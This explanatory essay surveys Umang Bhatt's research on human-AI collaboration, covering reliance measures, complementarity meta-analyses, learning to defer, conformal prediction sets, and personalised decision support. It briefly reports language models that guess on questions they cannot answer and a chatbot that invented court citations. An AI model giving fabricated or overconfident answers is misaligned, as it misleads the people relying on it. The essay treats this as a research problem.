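# Umang Bhatt on human-AI collaboration, deferral and appropriate reliance

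## Why the goal is appropriate reliance and not trust

People now make many decisions with an AI system's answer in front of them, such as a suggested diagnosis for a radiologist or suggested code for a programmer. Research on human-AI collaboration studies how to divide such work so that the decisions are better than either the person or the machine would make alone. Umang Bhatt is a machine learning researcher who works on this question, usually with co-authors and often drawing on cognitive science, philosophy and law. His website and CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an August announcement from Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence, list him as an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge. MBZUAI's *Umang Bhatt*, an undated staff page from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, instead lists him as affiliated faculty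 there and describes the Cambridge post as one he held before.

Bhatt's proposals concern three arrangements. A model can hand a case to a person when it is likely to get the case wrong, which researchers call deferral. A person can decide with AI help, in which case someone has to choose the kind of help. Or an organisation can withhold the help altogether, which Bhatt and the legal scholar Holli Sargeant call algorithmic resignation. Each arrangement needs a standard for good use of AI. Bhatt and his co-authors have argued since at least 2022 that getting people to trust AI more, a common answer, is the wrong target.

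### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system because they expect it to do well. Reliance is the behaviour of following an AI system's output or handing it a decision. Psychologists make the same distinction. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish between trust, trusting behaviour and trustworthiness.

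How much people trust a system can easily differ from how much they rely on it. A clerk with forty files left and an hour to go may accept suggestions from software they think poorly of, and a doctor who admires a diagnostic tool may ignore it because the case looks simple. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, with Bhatt as last author) lists several motives other than trust for relying on a system: saving time, reducing workload, avoiding risk and finding out what the system can do. Trust can also rise without any change in accuracy, as it did in one experiment on AI advice. So a hospital that surveys its staff and finds more trust in a new tool has learned little about how accurate their diagnoses are.

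Overreliance means following AI advice that a person should have rejected. Ibrahim and colleagues give the examples of a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole despite having the expertise to know better, and lawyers whose court brief cited six cases that a chatbot had made up. Underreliance means rejecting advice that a person should have followed, sometimes because they once saw the AI make a mistake. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it helps and rejecting it when it does not.

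Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, place these failures on a spectrum from opposition, their term for extreme distrust of algorithms, to loafing, with "algorithmic vigilance" as the ideal midpoint. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues including Bhatt, describes loafing as mindlessly adhering to a machine's recommendations out of reluctance to think them through. On this view, more trust helps someone near the distrustful end but pushes a vigilant user towards loafing. Zerilli and colleagues also doubt that explaining how an algorithm works is the best way to reach the midpoint. They think people may benefit more from hearing how confident the system is and how well it has performed, or from an arrangement that shifts tasks between person and machine as circumstances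 change.

A spectrum from too little to too much leaves out something important, though, as an invented example shows. An AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a person working alone is right on 75. Two users, Ana and Ben, see the AI's answer to each case before giving their own.

| User | Right AI answers followed (of 80) | Wrong AI answers followed (of 20) | Total followed | Final score |
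|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 72 | 8 | 80 | 84 |
| Ben | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |

Each question has only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one gives the right one. Ana therefore scores 84 (72 plus 12) and Ben 68 (64 plus 4), which is below the 75 he would have scored without the AI. Both rely on the AI 80% of the time, so they sit at the same point on any scale from distrust to complacency. But Ben follows 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so he would do as well by following the AI at random 80% of the time.

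If both users trusted the AI enough to accept every answer, each would score 80, so Ben would gain twelve points and Ana would lose four. Raising trust changes how much a person follows the AI, but Ana and Ben differ in which answers they follow.

Ana's 84 beats the AI's 80 and the unaided person's 75. When a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, this is called complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) formally defines it as a yes-or-no property of one way of working together, on a given task and dataset, and adds that it can go further than good reliance. When there are more than two options, a person and a model that exchange information may settle on an answer that neither proposed at the start, and that they could not have reached by choosing between their two original answers.

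### How often complementarity turns up

On average, combinations of people and AI do worse than the better of the two alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They reported results in Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations so that studies with different scales can be combined. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23.

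That average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI where people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI where the AI outperformed people (g = -0.54). Both patterns appeared in one of the pooled studies, which used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. In classifying bird images, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the advice. The meta-analysis did not test this hypothesis directly, but it would explain why people in Ana's position, slightly weaker than the AI but still able to improve on it, are uncommon. The analysis also found that showing people the AI's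 explanation or confidence made no significant difference, which casts doubt on the hopes that Zerilli and colleagues placed in confidence information.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the shortfall disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to expect newer systems to do better. The shortfall returned when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise in October 2026 on experiments with generative AI only (*AutoAnalysis*, 2026). They used AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 effect sizes came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35.

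The change from -0.23 to -0.35 is not good evidence of a decline. The confidence intervals overlap, the two sets have almost no studies in common, and the newer figure shrinks to -0.20 when eight outliers among the 54 experiments are removed. The authors checked the agents' work themselves, on 30 papers at each stage. The pool also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so the systems in it lag behind current ones. Still, the same pattern has now appeared in two nearly separate sets of studies. An encouraging newer result is that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although that comparison was exploratory and cannot show that dividing the work was the cause.

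Both meta-analyses average over very varied experiments, and complementarity does occur in some of them. It also occurred in a separate study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on some 2,100 written patient cases, described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Groups that combined doctors with AI systems were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone because the two made different errors. The same logic limits how well Ana can do. If her mistakes are independent of the AI's, at least one of them has the right answer on 95 of the 100 cases. She gets 84 right, so in 11 cases the right answer was available and she picked the other one.

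### What the usual measures pick up

Most experiments on reliance borrow a set-up from research on human advice. A participant, the "judge", receives a suggestion from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. In many versions the participant commits to an answer first, so that the researcher can see whether the suggestion changes it. Ibrahim and colleagues review three measures developed from this set-up.

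The simplest measure is agreement, which is how often the final answer matches the AI's. But people would often have given that answer anyway. If their mistakes were independent of the AI's, Ana and Ben would each match it on 65 of the 100 cases without seeing its output, so an agreement rate of 80% is a poor measure of the AI's influence.

Switch fraction avoids this problem and isolates the AI's influence by counting how often people drop their own first answer for the AI's. If Ana and Ben never abandon an answer that the AI shares, each initially disagrees with it on 35 cases and switches on 15, so both have a switch fraction of 43%. But 12 of Ana's switches correct a mistake and 3 introduce one, while Ben's correct 4 and introduce 11, a difference the measure doesn't capture.

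Weight of advice does a similar job for numerical estimates. It divides the distance a person moves by the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 40, hears 60 from the AI and settles on 55, they have given the advice a weight of 0.75. The formula does not include the true value, so the weight does not measure whether 55 was a good final answer.

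To get at appropriate reliance, researchers have to split the count by whether the advice was right. Ana follows 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, Ben 80% of each. Some researchers report such figures as a pair, others fold them into a sum or a ratio. (A sum or ratio is tidier, but it loses the information about which way a person errs.)

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that none of this works when the advisor is a chatbot. There may be no single moment of decision, because a user asks, objects, rephrases and asks again, and an early suggestion can shape how they see the problem before they accept anything. The output may also contain no single answer, as when a chatbot consulted about two job offers gives arguments for both. Even if it recommends one, the user may accept its reasons but take the other job, and then it is unclear whether they relied on it. Similarly, a writer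 may keep the structure of a chatbot's paragraph but discard its facts. And for much of what people bring to chatbots, such as a quarrel with a partner or a change of career, there is no answer key for judging whether the advice is right.

For these cases they propose to judge reliance by what happens to the user. Appropriate reliance means relying on the model and achieving the desired outcome. Overreliance means relying on it without achieving that outcome. Underreliance means not relying on it and failing, when only relying on it would have brought success. The outcome might be a correct fact, working code or the user's wellbeing, and researchers may have to wait days or weeks to observe it. The authors also want finer measures of behaviour: how much of a chatbot's draft remains in the final text, how its influence changes from turn to turn, how often users check sources, and how often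 they follow the model in controlled studies with planted errors.

On Ana's yes-or-no cases, the new definitions give the same results as the old, with 72 cases of appropriate reliance, 8 of overreliance and 8 of underreliance, except that the 12 cases in which she rightly overruled the AI get no label. Older work calls these correct self-reliance. The new definitions become a problem when the result of a decision depends partly on chance. Suppose an AI recommends a treatment that works for 90 patients in 100, and the doctor's own choice would have worked for 75. A doctor who always follows the recommendation is acting well, but ten of the 100 cases would count as overreliance. Taking reckless investment advice and getting lucky would count as appropriate reliance.

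A second gap is that the definition of overreliance ignores what would have happened otherwise. A failure counts as underreliance only if relying on the model would have prevented it, but a user who follows the model and fails is overrelying even if every alternative would have failed too. I think most researchers would grant that the shift to outcomes is right for open-ended uses, but these definitions label results more than decisions. A better definition would depend on whether following the advice was the best choice given what the user could have known. Researchers would estimate this over many cases, with some users randomly assigned to work without the AI, which is harder to do for career advice than for bird pictures.

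### Thin evidence and better models

Ibrahim and colleagues respond to two objections to making overreliance a priority. One is that there is little evidence of harm, mostly isolated cases. They agree, but attribute this partly to a lack of valid measures, and add that slow harms such as the loss of skills will be hard to undo by the time anyone documents them. This explains why the absence of evidence proves little, but it isn't evidence of harm. Their closest evidence is a count of incidents. They had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and kept those that all three judged to involve people relying on AI without adequate checking. These incidents increased between 2015 and 2025 and made up a sustained share of the total. Reports also increase with AI use and press attention, so the count shows that the problem is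 real but not how common it is.

The other objection is that the problem will fade as models improve, because models that make fewer errors will mislead people less often. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that the remaining errors become harder to detect as outputs grow more convincing, and that the law and society will still require human oversight.

People miss many AI errors. *EduPanel* (2026) planted mistakes in the judgments of an AI system that grades teaching videos and tested whether experts noticed them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs. They did not always act on the errors they noticed, and revised their own ratings 21% of the time when the AI was wrong and 17% of the time when it was right. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites 55% accuracy for medical trainees at detecting AI hallucinations, or fluent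 fabrications, and 44.2% in complex cases. These results show that errors are hard to spot now, but neither compares a weaker model with a stronger one, as the reply requires. It is plausible that errors become harder to spot as models improve, but this evidence does not test it.

Even if it is true, the number of accepted errors could still fall. If an AI is wrong 20 times in 100 and people accept 40% of its errors, they accept 8 errors. If the AI is wrong only 5 times in 100, they accept 4, even when they accept 80% of its errors.

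A stronger reason for worry is that review can make an accurate system worse even if its errors get no harder to spot. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that a reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. In yes-or-no cases, review improves on the AI alone only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, so *e* must exceed *f* / (*c* + *f*). With the catch and false-alarm rates from *EduPanel*, that threshold is about 18.5%, so a reviewer with those rates who acted on every doubt would lower the accuracy of a system that is right 90% of the time. This is only an illustration, since the experts in *EduPanel* were rating videos on a scale and often left their ratings unchanged.

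Ana has the same problem. She catches 60% of the AI's errors and overturns 10% of its right answers, which was enough to raise accuracy from 80% to 84% with the weaker AI. With a 95% accurate AI and the same judgment, she scores 88.5%. Of her 11.5 mistakes per 100 answers, 9.5 are right answers she overturned and only 2 are errors she missed. Underreliance has become the larger problem, much as Zerilli and colleagues expected. They wrote in 2022 that curbing aversion to algorithms would probably matter more in the longer term than curbing overuse. Ibrahim and colleagues' emphasis on overreliance is most justified when one missed error does far more harm than several needless corrections, as may be true of a drug dose.

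The calculation assumes that Ana's judgment stays as good as it was, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that it will not. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out long series of steps and ask a person to approve some of them. It revives Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is when the machine fails. Users who face one approval request after another stop reading them. Experienced developers trust an agent's plan to show what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues are arguing a position, and their evidence is uneven and partly self-reported, but the mechanism they describe would lower *c* just as *e* falls. Bhatt and six co-authors raised the same concern in *Science* in August 2026. According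 to CHIA, they want evaluations of AI to follow people over the long term and record whether working with a system strengthens their thinking or leads to overreliance and lost skills.

Human review can still be useful when a model is very accurate overall, because the threshold applies to the cases the person sees. A system that is wrong on 5% of all cases may be wrong on 40% of some recognisable kind, and a reviewer no better than Ana still adds a good deal on those cases.

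## When a model should hand a case to a person

A person adds most on the kinds of case that a model often gets wrong, so the model needs a way to recognise those cases and pass them on. It shouldn't simply pass on every case it is uncertain about, because the person may be even worse at those cases, as Madras, Pitassi and Zemel pointed out in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). They imagine a model that screens for skin cancer and does badly on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor who takes over does even worse on them, the model should answer anyway. It should also pass on any illnesses the doctor knows very well more readily than its uncertainty alone would suggest.

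### Learning to defer

Older methods, known as rejection learning, charge the model a fixed price for every case it passes on. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed price with the loss from the person's own answer:

loss on one case = (1 − *s*) × model's loss + *s* × person's loss

Here *s* is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it answers. Minimising the total over many cases teaches the model where both it and the person go wrong, so they called the method learning to defer. If the person were equally error-prone on every case, the method would reduce to the older one. They tested it on simulated decision-makers because good records of real ones were hard to get.

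Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned this into a small change to an ordinary classifier. Besides one output for each label, the model gets an extra output meaning "defer". The training data must contain the true label of each case and the person's answer to it. The loss is

loss = −log *p*(true label) − [person right] × log *p*(defer)

where the bracket is 1 if the person answered correctly and 0 if not. The outputs have to sum to one, so probability given to "defer" is taken from the labels, and deferring pays only where the person tends to be right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a model which fully minimises this loss defers exactly when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best label. Suppose the likeliest diagnosis for some kind of X-ray has a 60% chance of being correct and the radiologist is right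 80% of the time. The two outputs settle at 0.6/1.8 and 0.8/1.8, or 0.33 and 0.44, and the model defers.

The proof assumes a model flexible enough to represent any rule. Real models are limited, which is also the best reason for training the classifier and the deferral rule together. In Mozannar and Sontag's illustration, there are two groups of cases, the classifier can only draw a straight line, and the person is perfect on the larger group. It is best to fit the line to the smaller group and ignore the larger one. Yet *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that losses of this family lack a property called realizable *H*-consistency, so minimising the loss may fail to find a flawless combination of classifier and deferral rule even when a limited class of models contains one.

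### Sets with a coverage guarantee

A deferral rule determines who answers, but it doesn't show the person how uncertain the model is about the cases it keeps. A prediction set shows this uncertainty by listing several possible answers, and the list gets longer as the uncertainty grows. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the true answer at a chosen rate.

Conformal prediction starts with a score for each label, such as the probability that the classifier assigns to it. The developer then takes held-out cases with known answers, called calibration data, and records the true label's score in each. With 99 such cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest of these scores. For a new case, the prediction set includes every label that scores at or above the threshold. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration data, its true label's score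 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls below the threshold one time in ten. The sets therefore contain the true label 90% of the time however good the classifier is, though a bad classifier gives larger sets.

That figure is an average over all cases, so the guarantee can hold even if the sets contain the correct answer 97% of the time on easy cases and 70% on hard ones.

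### How D-CP combines the two

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, 2022) combined conformal prediction with deferral because prediction sets can be too long to help. They trained a classifier to about 65% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories. With one common scoring method, a fifth of the images got sets of more than 15 labels. Sending those images to a person after setting the threshold would not solve the problem, because the person might do no better on them and the coverage guarantee would no longer apply to the remaining images.

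Their method, D-CP, decides on deferral first:

1. Train the classifier with a "defer" output, or use some other learned deferral rule.
2. Run it on the calibration data and drop every case that it would defer.
3. Rescale the label probabilities of the remaining cases so that they sum to one, and set the threshold on those cases alone.
4. For each new case, either defer or show the set.

For the first step they used Mozannar and Sontag's loss with a weight *β*, between 0 and 1, on the second term:

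loss = −log *p*(true label) − *β* × [person right] × log *p*(defer)

Lowering *β* makes the model defer less often. With this weight included in the earlier calculation, the model should defer when *β* times the person's chance of being right is at least the chance that its best label is right. At *β* = 0.5, the person must be at least twice as likely to be right as the model.

The guarantee, for a chosen error rate *α*, is

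P(true label is in the set | case not deferred) ≥ 1 − *α*

The guarantee holds because the same rule filters the calibration cases and the new ones, so they remain comparable. On deferred cases the person gets no prediction set, and accuracy depends entirely on them. On the others, the guarantee means the right answer is usually in the set, but the person still has to pick it. Dropping calibration cases also makes the threshold less precise. Babbar and colleagues calculate that at a 20% deferral rate, the calibration data must be about 25% larger to compensate.

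In their experiments with people, the participant decides every case, and deferral only means that no suggestion appears. Used this way, D-CP saves the person no work. Its possible benefits are shorter lists and fewer misleading ones.

### What the experiments found

In the first study, Babbar and colleagues tested whether prediction sets help people label images. They recruited 30 people online and had them label 18 CIFAR-100 images. Half saw the model's single best answer, and half saw a 90% prediction set built with RAPS, a method that penalises unlikely labels to keep sets short.

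| Measure | Single answer | Prediction set | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.999 |
| Reported usefulness (out of 10) | 5.43 | 6.94 | 0.003 |
| Reported confidence (out of 10) | 7.21 | 7.88 | 0.082 |
| Reported trust (out of 10) | 5.87 | 8.00 | < 0.001 |

People shown sets of labels trusted the model much more than people shown a single answer, but they were no more accurate. The choice of images should have favoured the sets, which always contained the true label, while the single answer was wrong on six images. With 15 people in each group, the study can't rule out a difference in accuracy of several points in either direction. But the abstract's claim that sets improve team performance over single answers does not match this table, unless performance means trust and perceived usefulness.

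The next experiments used simulated experts. On CIFAR-100, deferring 20% of cases cut the average RAPS set from 3.75 labels to 2.36. The system's overall accuracy, which counts the model's top label as the answer when it does not defer, rose from 65.2% to 72.3% with one simulated expert who was right 70% of the time. The model scored 73.0% on the cases it kept, which implies that the expert scored about 69% on the rest. Since that is no better than the expert's average, the gain came from deferring cases the model handled poorly, not from choosing cases that suited the expert. On CIFAR-10H, which has ten categories and labels from real people, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 89.4% and the average set shrank from 1.91 labels to 1.49.

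A majority vote of five simulated experts raised the CIFAR-100 figure to 79.0%. This is slightly too high to fit the other numbers, because even perfect answers on the deferred fifth would bring the total only to 78.4%. Perhaps the model deferred a little more than 20% of cases in those runs.

The last study compared D-CP with plain RAPS sets on 15 images, with 60 people in two groups. Accuracy was 0.76 with D-CP and 0.67 with plain sets (p = 0.002). Reported trust was also higher, at 8.00 with D-CP and 6.87 with plain sets. For one forest image, the plain set listed willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile and lizard, while the D-CP group was told that the classifier was unsure and was leaving the decision to them.

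The selection of images makes this result hard to generalise. On 12 of the 15 images, both sets contained the truth and the D-CP set was shorter; accuracy on these was 0.88 against 0.81 (p = 0.058). On the other three, D-CP deferred and the plain set missed the truth. The averages imply that people got about 28% of those right without a suggestion and about 11% with the misleading set. The study therefore tests deferral only when the withheld advice is bad, whereas a real deferral rule will sometimes withhold a set that contains the right answer. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, object that such hand-picking also voids the coverage guarantee. The plain sets carried a 90% label but contained the truth on only 12 of the 15 images.

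People followed the misleading sets closely. On the three deferred images, 93% of answers in the plain-set group were wrong labels taken from the set. The participants were crowdworkers, though, and a specialist might reject a bad set more often. The simulations also assumed experts who were better than the model on average, a condition that was easier to meet with a model trained for only ten passes over the data. Babbar and colleagues argue that an expert who is better only on certain kinds of case would be enough, but they did not test such an expert.

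### A gap in the theorem

Babbar and colleagues also offer a flawed proof that deferral shortens the lists. They claim in Theorem 1 that if a deferral rule leaves the model with a lower average loss on the cases it keeps, the lists for those cases will contain fewer wrong labels on average. They reason that lower loss means a higher mean score for true labels, and that a higher mean gives a higher threshold. The second step doesn't follow, because the threshold depends on the lowest few scores, which can fall even when the mean rises.

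A counterexample can be built with just two labels, whose scores sum to one, and an error rate of 8%. There are 20 calibration cases, and the model defers the ten in which it gives each label a score of 0.5.

| | Before deferral | After deferral |
|---|---|---|
| True-label scores | 0.1 (one case), 0.5 (ten), 0.9 (nine) | 0.1 (one case), 0.9 (nine) |
| Mean score | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Average log loss | 0.51 | 0.33 |
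| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Wrong labels per set | 0.55 | 1 |

Before deferral, 8% of 20 is 1.6, so the threshold is the second-lowest score, 0.5. Afterwards 8% of 10 is 0.8, and the threshold is the lowest score, 0.1. Every set now contains both labels and is useless. (This uses the simple quantile in the paper's definition. With the usual correction for small samples, the example needs more cases in the same proportions.)

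The deferral rule is reasonable, because a model should hand over coin-flip cases if the person can do better than chance. But the model keeps the one case on which it is confidently wrong, because that case looks just like the nine easy ones. Confident errors therefore rise from 5% of all cases to 10% of those it keeps, which is more than the 8% that the threshold can ignore. The threshold rises only if the deferred cases include more than their share of the lowest true-label scores. This often happens, because doubtful cases tend to have low scores, but lower average loss does not guarantee it.

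The measured reductions in average set size are still valid, and they appeared on both image collections, with all three scoring methods and at every deferral rate tried. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a reduction for another model, so the developer has to check.

### Do shorter sets lead to better decisions?

Cresswell and colleagues later tested sets on more people, in a preregistered randomised trial with 450 participants and three tasks: recognising objects in photographs, naming the emotion in online comments and classifying names in sentences. Participants got either no help, the model's top three labels, or a conformal set with the same coverage as the top three. They were more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three on every task. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three. The sets helped most when they contained a single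 label.

This is better evidence for sets that vary in length than the 2022 studies provided. But the trial had no group that saw a single answer, so it did not test the comparison on which Babbar and colleagues found no gain. On two of the three tasks, the model alone beat people who had its help (it scored 67.2% by itself on the emotion task), so only object recognition showed complementarity.

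Making prediction sets shorter at the same coverage is not always the right aim. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* that conformal sets can be far from the best ones for a person who must choose from them. In their example, three labels have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The person can tell the second from the third perfectly but confuses both with the first. The best set leaves out the likeliest label and offers the other two, which gives an accuracy of 0.60. Conformal sets add labels in order of probability, so they cannot include those two without the first, and their accuracy is at most 0.49. The best set contains the true label only 60% of the time, so requiring higher coverage would lead to worse decisions in this example.

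De Toni and colleagues also proved that finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general, and that even approximating it is hard. Their simpler method adds labels one at a time according to how much each should help. By its own estimate of the person's accuracy, this method never does worse than standard conformal sets, but it needs to know which labels the person confuses. D-CP uses information about the person only to decide when to defer, not to choose which labels to include.

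People who may answer outside a conformal set must also decide how to use it, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes the best use as "underdefined". A set of three labels does not show whether one is far more likely than the others, so two sensible people could treat it differently.

### How people react when the AI holds back

Language models face a similar choice between answering and abstaining, and some guess far more often than others. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4% of the questions it could not answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 51% when Artificial Analysis reported on it in September 2026. Abstaining more often would spare users some false answers, but it may also change how they treat the answers they do get.

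Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied 455 people making eight personal finance decisions. One group's AI advised on every decision, while the other group's AI withheld advice on two of the first six. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on those.

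Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, those whose AI always gave advice accepted 38.2% of its recommendations, and those whose AI sometimes abstained accepted 53.3%. For everyone else, the rates were 73.4% and 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it caused a rise. On questions they had first answered wrongly, self-rated experts who always received advice went from accepting 56.7% of recommendations to accepting 41.4%, while those whose AI sometimes abstained went from 60.6% to 67.2%. Actual accuracy did not predict who responded this way. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to relief from the effort of weighing advice, but by their own estimate that relief explains only about 2 points of a 15-point difference.

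Because the abstentions were random and the advice was always sound, the study isolates the reaction to abstention itself, but it can't show whether these experts would also have accepted more bad advice. The result complicates learning to defer, which trains on a record of where the person was right and assumes that the person will keep answering the same way. If deferring on some cases changes how people handle the rest, the record goes out of date once the system is in use, and the developer has to collect it again with the deferral rule running.

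### Doubts that a percentage does not capture

Learning to defer and conformal prediction both need training or calibration cases with known answers. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) argues that much professional uncertainty is of a different kind. For example, a patient may keep coming back with vague, changing complaints that might point to domestic abuse. A model can put a probability on each medical condition, but the doctor also has to decide whether to ask about abuse directly, given the risks of disclosure, and what to write in the record. More data would not settle these questions, because reasonable doctors can read the same situation differently and professional norms change. The paper calls this hermeneutic uncertainty, as distinct from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing information. It lists conformal prediction among the advances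 that do not address hermeneutic uncertainty.

Delacroix and colleagues want the system to prompt the doctor to look more widely in such cases, for instance by suggesting that the doctor leave more time for the patient's own account. They also want professional communities to decide together when such prompts appear and how to word them. For domestic violence, those deciding might include doctors, ethicists and patient advocates.

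The objection to treating every doubt as a probability is sound and identifies a limit of D-CP, which has no value for "person right" to put into its loss when there is no agreed right answer. But the proposal still needs some numbers. A prompt about possible abuse has to appear for some patients and not for others, and whatever triggers it will miss some victims and wrongly flag some families. A committee can choose the wording and decide which mistake is worse, but it will need error rates to know how often the system makes each. *Beyond Quantification* reports no trial of such a process, so it is unknown whether doctors would notice more with these prompts or learn to click past them.

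## Which help each person should see

D-CP gives every user the same help on a given case. Yet help that improves one person's answer can spoil another's. One radiologist may read a chest X-ray better with a model's prediction on the screen, while a colleague does better after hearing from a senior radiologist. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, propose that a system should learn which help suits whom. (Bhatt and Valerie Chen contributed equally, and a coin flip decided the order of their names.)

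Bhatt and colleagues call the rule for choosing which help a person sees a decision support policy. For each case, it picks one form of help from a list, which can include no help, and the person then makes the decision. In learning to defer, the model decides some cases itself and needs a record of the person's past answers. A hospital has no such record for a doctor on their first day, let alone one that covers every form of help. Their method therefore starts with no data on the person and learns as the person works.

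### How the policy learns

Let *r*(*A*, *x*) be the chance that this person gets case *x* wrong after seeing help *A*. If the policy π shows help *A* on case *x* with probability π(*A* | *x*), the person's expected loss is

L(π) = average over cases *x* of Σ π(*A* | *x*) × *r*(*A*, *x*)

where the sum runs over the forms of help. For each case this is a weighted average of error rates, so it is lowest when all the weight goes to the smallest one:

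best policy for case *x* = the help *A* with the smallest *r*(*A*, *x*)

A hypothetical person answers equal numbers of mathematics and biology questions and can work alone or with a model's answer on the screen.

| Policy | Error in mathematics | Error in biology | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Always show the model | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Show it in biology only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

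Someone else may have the opposite pattern, with the model cutting their error from 0.5 to 0.2 in mathematics but raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 in biology. If this person got the model's help only in biology, their average error would be 0.45, worse than if they always or never got it. Matching help to the person therefore adds to the gain from matching it to the kind of case.

Nobody knows these error rates in advance. Bhatt and colleagues built a tool, Modiste (after the word for a dressmaker), that estimates them as it goes:

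1. Show the person a case with the help that the current policy selects.
2. Record whether the person's answer was wrong.
3. Update the estimated error for each form of help on similar cases.
4. On the next case, choose the help with the lowest estimate, adjusted to allow some exploration.

Without exploration, a model that happened to mislead someone on the first two mathematics questions might never appear on a mathematics question again. Statisticians call this a contextual bandit problem, in which the best option depends on the situation and the algorithm gets feedback only on the option it tried.

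Modiste comes in two versions. The first, LinUCB, estimates the person's error under each form of help as a weighted sum of the case's features. It then subtracts a bonus that is larger for help with few trials, which makes that help more likely to be tried again. The second, the nearest-neighbour version, finds the most similar past cases and averages the person's errors under each form of help. In the study with people, it used eight neighbours and chose the form of help at random for the first 25 cases and about one time in ten after that. Eight neighbours spread over three forms of help leave only two or three observations for each, so the estimates are rough, but they can follow patterns that a weighted sum cannot.

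### Simulated users and real ones

Bhatt and colleagues first measured the error rates of 20 people under each form of help and used those rates to simulate users. One task was to name the animal in a picture with no help, a model's prediction, or the spread of other people's labels. The other was to answer exam questions with or without a language model. The figures below are for simulated users whose best form of help depended on the kind of case. They show excess loss, which is how far a user's error rate was above the lowest that user could reach, over the last 10 of 100 cases.

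| Policy | Images | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always working alone | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Always the model | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Always other people's labels | 0.27 | not offered |
| One learned policy for everyone | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Modiste, LinUCB | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Modiste, nearest neighbours | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The nearest-neighbour version came closest to the best possible policy on both tasks. On images, LinUCB did worse than the shared policy, which was a majority vote of ten policies learned for other people. Personalising with a poorly fitting method can therefore be worse than not personalising. No policy made a difference for users who made the same errors whatever help they saw.

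Counting only the last ten cases leaves out mistakes made during the learning period. In a session of 60 questions, help is chosen at random for 25, or about 40%, and a user who always saw the most useful help might make fewer mistakes over the whole session. The learning period is worthwhile only if the person goes on doing the same kind of work.

In the study with real users, 30 of the 80 participants labelled images of animals. The researchers had blurred and speckled all the images except those of birds. The model was always right on deer and cats and always wrong on the other animals, while other people's labels were informative only for horses and frogs. People using the nearest-neighbour version made fewer errors than people under any other policy (p < 0.001 for each comparison).

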